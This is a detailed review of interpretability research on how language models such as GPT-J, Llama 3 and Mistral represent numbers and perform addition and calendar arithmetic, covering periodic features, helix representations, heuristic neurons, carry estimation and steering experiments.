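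| Model | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 4 | mod 8 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
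| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Decimal remainders are almost perfectly readable in every model, including GPT-2, whose tokeniser split numbers irregularly. Neat three-digit chunking therefore isn't necessary for them.

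In some models, remainders unrelated to ten are readable too. At mod 3, Llama-3-8B scores 99.8, Mamba-2.8B 99.4 and DeepSeek-V3 98.8, and DeepSeek-V3 also scores 84.4 at mod 7 and 92.0 at mod 9. None of 3, 7 and 9 divides a power of ten, so neither decimal digits nor three-digit chunks offer an obvious explanation for these scores. Llama-3-8B scores only 54.5 at mod 8, although 8 divides 1,000, which is the opposite of what we would expect if chunk size determined which remainders become readable. Fu and colleagues note that such remainders become readable in larger or newer models, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2.8B does much better at mod 3 than Falcon-Mamba-7B.

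The result for Llama-3-8B also shows why a readable remainder need not play a part in addition. When Feucht and colleagues searched for periods in the sums of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, they could not reliably recover period 3.

For numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers at the last token. Kappa for the last digit (*n* mod 10) was at least 98 in all seven models tested, while kappa for *n* mod 7 stayed at chance. They consider multi-token numbers a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. But the last token always contains the last digit, so the high scores for *n* mod 10 don't require the model to combine tokens.

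*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number for which all the models agreed, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of the cutoff. The models also all have tokens for 0 to 999 and learned mainly from English text, so their agreement doesn't show how much the tokeniser and the text each contribute.

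At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception to this universality. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe built from waves to recover the exact value of a number from its embedding. The probe was almost perfect for most models, and it scored zero when they shuffled the embeddings among the numbers. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern, but that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the Llama models they tested. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require a wave pattern in the embeddings, although later layers might still construct one.

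Kadlčík and colleagues also changed some embeddings to test whether the model uses the pattern. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, their probe misread the tokens 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted these four embeddings to fit the pattern of the rest, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the model uses the pattern, but four tokens are a very small sample.

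### How text arranges months in a circle

Text can also produce periodic patterns that aren't decimal. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the months come to form a circle. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Methods such as word2vec in effect learn from

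$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For months, this quantity depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April have about the same value as September and October.

In a table of such values, each row is the row above shifted by one month. Tables of this kind always break down into waves around the year. Because months occur together less often the further apart they are, the slowest wave is the strongest, and it gives month *m* the coordinates

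$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

up to a scale factor. These twelve points form a circle of period 12. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings and found similar circles inside large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other kinds of symmetry and recovered the circle of months as a special case.

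When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their statistics for English Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left out May because it has other meanings. Words like "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others, and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that last digits remain partly readable when no two numbers can interact.

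The theory doesn't explain the decimal spikes so directly. If numbers occurred together more often the closer they were, long-period waves would dominate and period 10 would not stand out. A peak at period 10 would require numbers ten apart to occur together unusually often, or round numbers to be used differently from their neighbours. The second possibility fits the evidence on rounding, but it breaks the symmetry the proof assumes.

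The theory correctly predicts that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months of the year in a circle, but neither the text statistics nor the circle would have shown that the model adds months in base ten.

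## How trained models add plain numbers

Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 823 than 834. If it stored the total as one slightly noisy quantity, 834 would be the more likely error because it is much closer to 833.

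They also asked Llama which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. It was right for 94% of the pairs when that digit was the units, 97% when it was the tens and 92% when it was the hundreds. If Llama were comparing noisy quantities, 121 and 821 should have been far easier for it to tell apart than 121 and 128.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva therefore tried to read each digit of a number separately. They trained one probe per digit to map the model's internal state to a position on a circle, with ten positions in base 10, twelve in base 12 and so on. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200, always reading the state at the number's last token. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers.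 Probes for other bases did much worse, typically reaching 20% at most, although base 5 did relatively well. Reading the whole number from a single circle with 2,000 positions gave the right answer for less than 1% of the numbers.

This scoring method lowers the scores of small bases, because a number counts as correct only if all its digits are right. Numbers up to 2,000 have as many as eleven binary digits, and if each digit is right 87% of the time, all eleven are right only about 22% of the time. But bases 9, 11 and 12 need up to four digits, just as base 10 does, so the scoring method doesn't explain base 10's advantage over them.

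The probes were trained only on numerals, but they also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. For "zero" to "fifty" in Llama, they reached 68.6% in the best layer.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form *x* + 0 = and reversed the part of the internal state that lay along one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 modulo 10, so changing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar intervention that treated the number as a single quantity succeeded less than 1% of the time.

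The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low success rate means the model may also represent the same number in other ways. The researchers also had to multiply the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Because adding 0 requires only copying, the experiment shows that the circles help carry a number to the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to add.

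### Two tokenisers, one result

Llama has one token for 375 and Mistral has three, yet both models have all three decimal digits available at the last token. Llama must extract the digits from a single token, while Mistral must copy the 3 and the 7 from earlier positions. This is evidence against the idea that models just keep numbers in the form the tokeniser provides, because Llama would then store 375 as a single digit in base 1,000.

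The agreement between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B doesn't count against every tokeniser account. Chunking numbers from the left could itself lead Llama to separate digits, so the two tokenisers might produce the same result in different ways. The comparison is also a weak control, because different companies trained the models on different text and with different vocabularies, and one of these other differences could have cancelled an effect of the tokeniser. Both models also learned from text written in decimal, so their agreement can't distinguish the influence of the text from that of a learned method of addition.

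### Adding angles

A model that represents numbers as points on circles could add them by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, trace this idea to research on small networks that learned only modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that a one-layer network solved this task by adding angles, a method later called the Clock.

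The difficulty is that a model stores a position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. The model needs products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On the circle of period 10, the 7 in 47 + 38 is at 252°, with coordinates (−0.309, −0.951), and the 8 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The first formula gives −0.095 − 0.905 = −1 and the second gives −0.294 + 0.294 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of the sum, 85.

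On the circle of period 100, the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°. They add up to 306°, the position of 85, and the period-10 circle rules out the neighbours 84 and 86. 85 and 185 have the same position on both circles, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the answer's size.

### A rough answer and an exact remainder

Zhou and colleagues found these two kinds of information in GPT-2-XL. They trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. Each answer was a single token. They then read off the model's preferred answer after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, it was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct number. Later layers made it exact. In the sum 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers.

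They then broke the scores for all possible answers down into waves and removed some of them. They counted periods up to about 10 as fast waves and longer periods as slow waves. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Waves removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this split between the MLPs and attention. When the slow waves were removed from the MLPs, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Removing the fast waves from attention led to errors of less than 6. These results are better evidence that the model uses the waves to add than spikes in the embeddings are.

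Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on the same sums from scratch. It reached 94.44% accuracy, developed no periodic features and was often off by one. Trained from scratch, the smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95%. When they gave it the published GPT-2's embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

The tokeniser and the sums were the same with and without the published embeddings, so together they were not enough to produce periodic features. This agrees with the theory for sums whose answers fit in one token. GPT-2 had already learned periods 2, 5 and 10 from text. But the comparison doesn't prove that the periods alone raised the accuracy, because the published embeddings also contain other information about numbers, such as their approximate size.

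Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two models that were given four worked examples in the prompt but no extra training on sums. In one of them, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, 93% of errors were multiples of 10. They could not examine the internal states of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all the errors those models made were multiples of 10. These errors are consistent with circles, but a model that stored separate digits in some other way would make the same mistakes.

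### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without any extra training. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J got right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They described the internal state for a number *n* as a combination of nine quantities:

$$n,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\ \text{ and }\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

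The pattern combines a straight line with four circles. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so the whole pattern is called a generalised helix.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the model's state at that number with a nine-quantity helix reconstruction of its state for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In the best layer, copying in the model's own state for the right number raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, a nine-dimensional statistical summary with no assumption about circles by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix from the model's state did about as much damage as deleting the entire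 state.

The helix worked almost as well for subtracting 23. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, it did worse than the statistical summary, so GPT-J must also store numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

The decimal periods are partly an assumption of the method, since Kantamneni and Tegmark chose period 100 partly because ordinary numbers are decimal. Their spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but disappeared with 361, although period 2 mattered in the interventions. The experiments therefore show that GPT-J uses something close to these circles, but are weaker evidence on whether other periods would have fitted equally well.

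GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in stages. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, bring the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine quantities for *a* + *b* described the last token's state better than a statistical summary with 27 dimensions. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a similar sequence in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, where attention carries the numbers to the last token, the MLPs combine them, and the answer emerges only in the late layers.

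This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who attributed the exact remainder mainly to attention. But five of the twenty most important attention heads in GPT-J pass on an answer that earlier MLPs computed. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, removing fast waves from attention would damage the last digit even if the MLPs had computed it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could complete 80% of the sums with about 1% of its neurons when they held the rest at their average activity. When they replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

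Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the MLPs receive helices for *a* and *b* and produce one for *a* + *b*, but they could not isolate where the model performs the multiplication in the trigonometric formulas. Feucht and colleagues have since identified 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the answer helix had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama's MLPs, which can multiply two inputs directly, allow it to use additional methods.

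GPT-J could in principle add numbers as positions along a line, without using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to its internal states for 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but the line was still too imprecise for addition. Adding with it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

### A bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied many of the same models and concluded that they have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers describe these neurons as implementing a "bag of heuristics", a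 collection of simple rules that each slightly raise the scores of plausible answers.

In the sum 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. The main types of rule are:

- **Range:** a number in the question, or the answer, lies within certain limits.
- **Remainder:** a number leaves a particular remainder, such as 0 when divided by 2.
- **Digit pattern:** a number has particular digits in particular places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
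- **Equal numbers:** both numbers in the question are the same.
- **Several results:** a neuron supports a few unrelated answers, which the researchers defined only for division.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. Their standard was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if the rule applied to 60% of the questions that activated it most. The possible rules also include some that are not decimal, such as those based on the remainder after division by 3, 7, 11 or 13.

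To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on questions where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other questions. They attribute the remaining accuracy to overlap between rules, since a question such as 226 − 68 satisfies many of them at once. Removing neurons drawn from all the rules that applied to a question reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer left almost no correct answers, even at the earliest point in training when the model was good at arithmetic.

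All four models can put several digits in one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

### Carrying before the digits arrive

The sums in these experiments all had single-token answers, so the models never had to anticipate a carry from a later token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units carry. A model that looks only at the tens would have to guess between 3 and 4.

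They tested the proposal with groups of 100 sums that differed in how carries arose. The table shows how often Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the first digit right:

| Situation | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, but tens do not | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
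| Tens add up to 9, units do not carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |

The models do poorly where the proposal predicts, but still better than the 50% that guessing would give. Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that one-column lookahead should get 97.4% of first digits right overall, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% that the two models achieved. They treat all nineteen possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so guessing in those cases would lower the figure to about 95%. Both comparisons suggest that the units have some influence on the first digit, though not enough to always get it right.

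Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that allows for partial influence. They studied Qwen3-4B, which also uses single-digit tokens, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, from the columns to the right. If $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, it is

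$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column then gives 5 + 1 = 6, the first digit of 651.

If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, mistakes should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that errors were common near 1 and 2 and rare around 1.5. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80).

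The same idea can account for Baeumel and colleagues' results. In 147 + 255, Φ for the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so noise of 0.05 would make the model miss the carry about a third of the time. Across all sums where the tens add up to 9, this noise level predicts that the first digit is correct about 76% of the time when the units don't carry and 69% when they do. The measured values were 71% and 86%, and 77% and 81%. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and longer sums, but these predictions are closer to the measured values than the 50% that strict one-column lookahead predicts.

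Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama 3 six-digit sums, which it processes as two three-digit chunks. Accuracy on the last digit of the first chunk dropped sharply in sums such as 111382 + 111634, where the hundreds add up to 9 and the tens carry. They conclude that Llama also looks ahead by one decimal digit, despite its larger tokens. But the right-hand chunks add up to 1,016, just above the 1,000 at which a carry begins. A model that only estimated whether the chunks reached 1,000 would have the same difficulty, without using decimal digits. Comparing problems whose right-hand chunks add up to about 905 with those where they add up to about 995 would help distinguish the two explanations. One-digit lookahead should produce equally many errors in both cases, while noisy estimation should produce more near 995.

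Wen and colleagues also pushed the state in Qwen3-4B's last layer along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one, and the written digit changed accordingly. States closer to a boundary needed a smaller push. The researchers tested this in detail on only one set of sums.

Two probes, one for the sum of the current column and one for Φ, also corrected some of the mistakes, raising the accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, accuracy rose to 96.0% when the true carry was supplied, but only to 90.5% when the true column sum was. The carry is therefore the main weakness. Most of this evidence comes from the final layer, so it shows more about the result of the calculation than about the steps that produce it.

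### One algorithm or many rules

Φ is the total of everything to the right, divided by a power of ten. So Qwen3-4B seems to combine an exact column sum with an approximate size, much as GPT-2-XL combines an exact remainder with an approximate answer. The continuous carry account and the Clock are compatible because they describe different parts of a calculation. A circle can provide the last digit of a column sum, while the model estimates the carry from size.

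The disagreement between the Clock and the bag of rules is partly about names. For example, a neuron's input might be a wave of period 10 that peaks when the answer ends in 8. The wave has height 1 at 8, 0.81 at 7 and 9, and less elsewhere. If the neuron responds only when its input is above 0.9, it responds only to answers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a digit pattern, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the answer helix.

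Range rules can arise in the same way. A period-100 wave that peaks at 165 is above 0.6 from 51 to 79 and from 151 to 179, and the linear part of the helix can separate the two ranges. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part, and object only to the claim that they are the entire mechanism.

Switching off one type of neuron can't distinguish between the two descriptions, because removing the neurons that respond to even answers should harm even answers most even if those neurons are part of a Clock. The more important difference is whether the model first computes *a* + *b* and then uses the result, or whether many neurons respond to the two numbers independently and their outputs are added together. Deleting the answer helix after layer 18 of GPT-J would test this directly. Later neurons should lose their patterns if they depend on the helix for the answer, but keep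 them if they depend on the original numbers.

The Clock account would also gain support if researchers found the multiplication step and could replace the relevant neurons with its formulas with little loss of accuracy. The results for GPT-J partly meet this test. The bag-of-rules account would gain support if the model relied heavily on neurons with irregular patterns, and if errors clustered in particular combinations of numbers for which it lacked effective rules. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama's first layer that responds to numbers near 17 and near 170, which share digits but not size. A small set of waves does not naturally describe this pattern. However, they did not find that fewer rules applied when the model answered incorrectly. The rules only gave the correct answer slightly less support.

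The models may also add in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark's most detailed evidence comes from GPT-J, and Nikankin and colleagues' comes from Llama 3 8B. Both papers could be correct if GPT-J uses a mostly regular method and Llama 3 8B uses a less regular one.

The model has learned a computation, because its parts combine two numbers and changing those parts changes the answer. A learned computation can start with a rough answer and correct it with several overlapping remainders, rather than carrying exactly from right to left as taught at school. It can still fail when it is hard to tell whether a carry is needed.

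## Adding months, weekdays and hours inside Llama-3.1-8B

If Llama-3.1-8B added months by rotating around a circular representation of the months, adding six months to August would be a half turn to February, and the model would not need decimal features.

The main support for this idea comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months in circles, and then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". To test whether the models used the circle, they moved the internal state at the starting month's token to another month's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the state with an average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in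 the whole state from a question about the other month.

The models therefore read the starting month from its place on the circle. They might still not add by rotating around it, because a model could equally well find August on the circle, convert it to 8 and then add 6. The evidence about how they add was weaker. At the last token of Mistral's weekday questions, Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days, and what remained formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the late MLPs might produce this circle with something like the Clock method. GPT-2 also has a circle for the months but answered 10 of 144 month questions correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

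### Errors after December

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of starting point and offset, with offsets of up to two full cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours). An answer wraps around if the count passes the end of the cycle, as it does for six months after August.

| Task | Questions | Accuracy | Without wrap-around | With wrap-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
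| Weekdays, counting from Monday | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Plain sums of numbers up to 100 | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

If the model added months by rotating around a circle, passing December should make no difference. Adding four months is a 120° turn whether the starting month is January or November, and the circle has no endpoint at December.

Any offset above twelve months wraps around, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. With offsets of up to twelve months, the model was right 81.9% of the time. It made no mistakes without wrap-around, so it must have answered about 52 of the 78 wrapped questions correctly, or 67%.

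However, the gap depends heavily on the wording. Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions also include 78 that wrap around, and Llama 3 8B got only one of the 144 wrong. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used the same wording with Llama-3.1-8B and report 95% accuracy, so the model got at least about nine in ten of the wrapped questions right, even if all its mistakes were among them. Both teams considered only the names of months as possible answers, which makes the task easier. But Feucht and colleagues also saw accuracy on months fall from 81% to 19% when they asked what month a pregnant woman would give birth. The wrap-around errors alone are therefore weak evidence against rotation.

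### Swapping one quantity at a time

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model adds. This method copies only a few directions of the internal state at one position, whereas ordinary patching copies the complete state, including the month, the offset and everything else. Training selects the directions while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and a second prompt asks for six months after October. To isolate the starting month, the researchers want a swap that makes the model answer the first prompt as if it asked for two months after October, which is December. If the states are $h_o$ in the original prompt and $h_c$ in the second, the swap produces

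$$h=h_o+RR^\top(h_c-h_o)$$

The columns of *R* are the chosen directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Training adjusts *R* until the swap gives the intended answer as often as possible. Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough for months and weekdays.

Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task, using only questions that the model answered correctly, and tested on another 512. The table shows how often a swap at the last token gave the intended answer. For the two inputs, they made the swap just before the MLP in layer 18, and for the answer, just after it. (The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0.)

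| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The offset reaches the last token around layer 15, and the starting month arrives shortly before the layer-18 MLP. After that MLP, swapping the starting month works about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer begins to work. Much of the combining of month and offset must therefore happen in that MLP. Plain sums differ a little, because the model has already partly combined the two numbers by the time they reach the last token.

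A search with this much freedom can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, so these results need support from other tests. The researchers can still use them to decide where to look for the circle. If the model had reached its answer by rotating around the month circle, one would expect a circle of answers at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

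They may have missed a fainter circle, since they searched only the five directions in which the states varied most. Engels and colleagues also failed to find Mistral's circle of answers in the most variable directions, and found it only after subtracting the effects of the two inputs.

The weekday circle is also less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's state around it in small, equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between neighbouring days, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very late on Monday" lies a little towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly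 small shifts. These results are consistent with a model that identifies the day and then converts it into a number. They don't rule out rotation, because rotating by whole days would also produce only seven positions.

### Moving a sum into a month question

A better test is to copy the sum from one kind of question into another. Feucht and colleagues ran the prompt 6+8= and copied its answer into a month question at layer 18, along the directions that the search had found for sums and for months. The model answered February. With sums copied this way, it gave the right month about as often as it does on ordinary month questions. For weekdays and hours, it gave the right answer at least 40% of the time.

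They then did the reverse and copied the answer to "six months after August" into a plain sum, and the model wrote 14. Across the month questions, copying in this direction produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never made the model more likely to name a month.

The best evidence against rotation at layer 18 comes from sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March and so share one position on a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the layer 18 states for these sums into plain sums, the model wrote 3 for one and 15 for the other. The state must therefore contain more than the answer's position in the year.

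The transplants sometimes produce answers that are 100 too high. After a transplant of 14, the model also gives 114 a raised probability, and sometimes ranks it above 14. Feucht and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because counting months never requires the hundreds. Decimal circles would lead to this confusion. Their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on all six circles, and telling them apart requires other information. A circle of period 12 would instead confuse 14 with 2 and 26. If the other information comes from the sum that receives the transplant, 114 should be more common when that sum is itself above 100, which would be easy to check.

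Transplants also show where many of the wrap-around errors arise. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting two years (24 months) leaves 6. When the model got such questions wrong, Feucht and colleagues copied its internal answer into a plain sum, and the correct total, such as 30, came out in 63% of interventions. So the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month. It is right for 68% of totals from 13 to 24, where it must subtract one year, but only 31% of totals from 25 to 36, where it usually must subtract two. Sums transplanted from addition prompts lead to much the same pattern of errors.

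Nobody has yet explained how the model gets from 14 to February, a step that Feucht and colleagues left to future work. The model does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it probably doesn't rely on a general method for taking remainders.

The late circle may simply be the form in which the model prepares its output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along the circles of weekdays and months in the same model closely matched the corresponding distances in the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. If so, Engels and colleagues' circle of answers in Mistral would come after the addition, although nobody has shown this.

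### Steering with circles learned from plain sums

Distributed alignment search had used month questions to find the directions for months. Feucht and colleagues wanted directions found without month questions, so they used probes trained only on plain sums. These probes read the total's position on the circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

They used these probes to overwrite totals in the cyclic tasks. For "four months after March", the total is 3 + 4 = 7. To change it to 6, they moved the state from 180° to 0° on the circle of period 2, from 144° to 72° on the circle of period 5, and from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10, with matching changes for periods 20 and 50. The model should then answer June instead of July.

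If $\hat c$ and $\hat s$ are the cosine and sine that the probe reads for period *T*, and $r_T$ is their distance from the centre of the circle, the intervention for a new total *n′* is

$$(\hat c,\hat s)\;\longrightarrow\;10\,r_T\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

Averaged over all prompts, the answers followed the new total in every task. Later layers therefore probably read months, weekdays and hours from the same directions they use for ordinary totals.

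However, the factor of 10 makes each circle ten times its natural size, and Feucht and colleagues take the need for it as a sign that the circles alone don't fully control what happens in later layers. Even at that size, the steering mostly failed for "three months after January", though it worked for most targets with "seven months after January". In a footnote, Goodfire calls its own story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The experiment shows that later layers can use these circles to choose a month. It gives less evidence of how much those layers rely on the circles at their normal size, when other information about the total may have more influence.

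*Algorithms in a real LLM*, a write-up on a personal website, reproduced the experiment with separate code and found the same six periods at the same layer. Steering produced the intended answer 60% of the time for plain sums, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months. Random guessing would succeed 14% of the time for weekdays and 8% for months.

The model seems to keep using its decimal method when it is trained further on month questions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes training a small set of additional parameters on these questions, with the usual loss and the correct month as the target. At layer 18, the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 became sharper, and those of other periods did not. A short round of training tends to improve whatever method a model already has, so this result suggests that the model was already using decimal circles, but it doesn't show that they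 are the best way to add months.

Weekdays fit the pattern less well, perhaps because they have no agreed numbering. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted weekday totals into plain sums, the results were four too high, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They admit that this is messy and don't claim to understand it.

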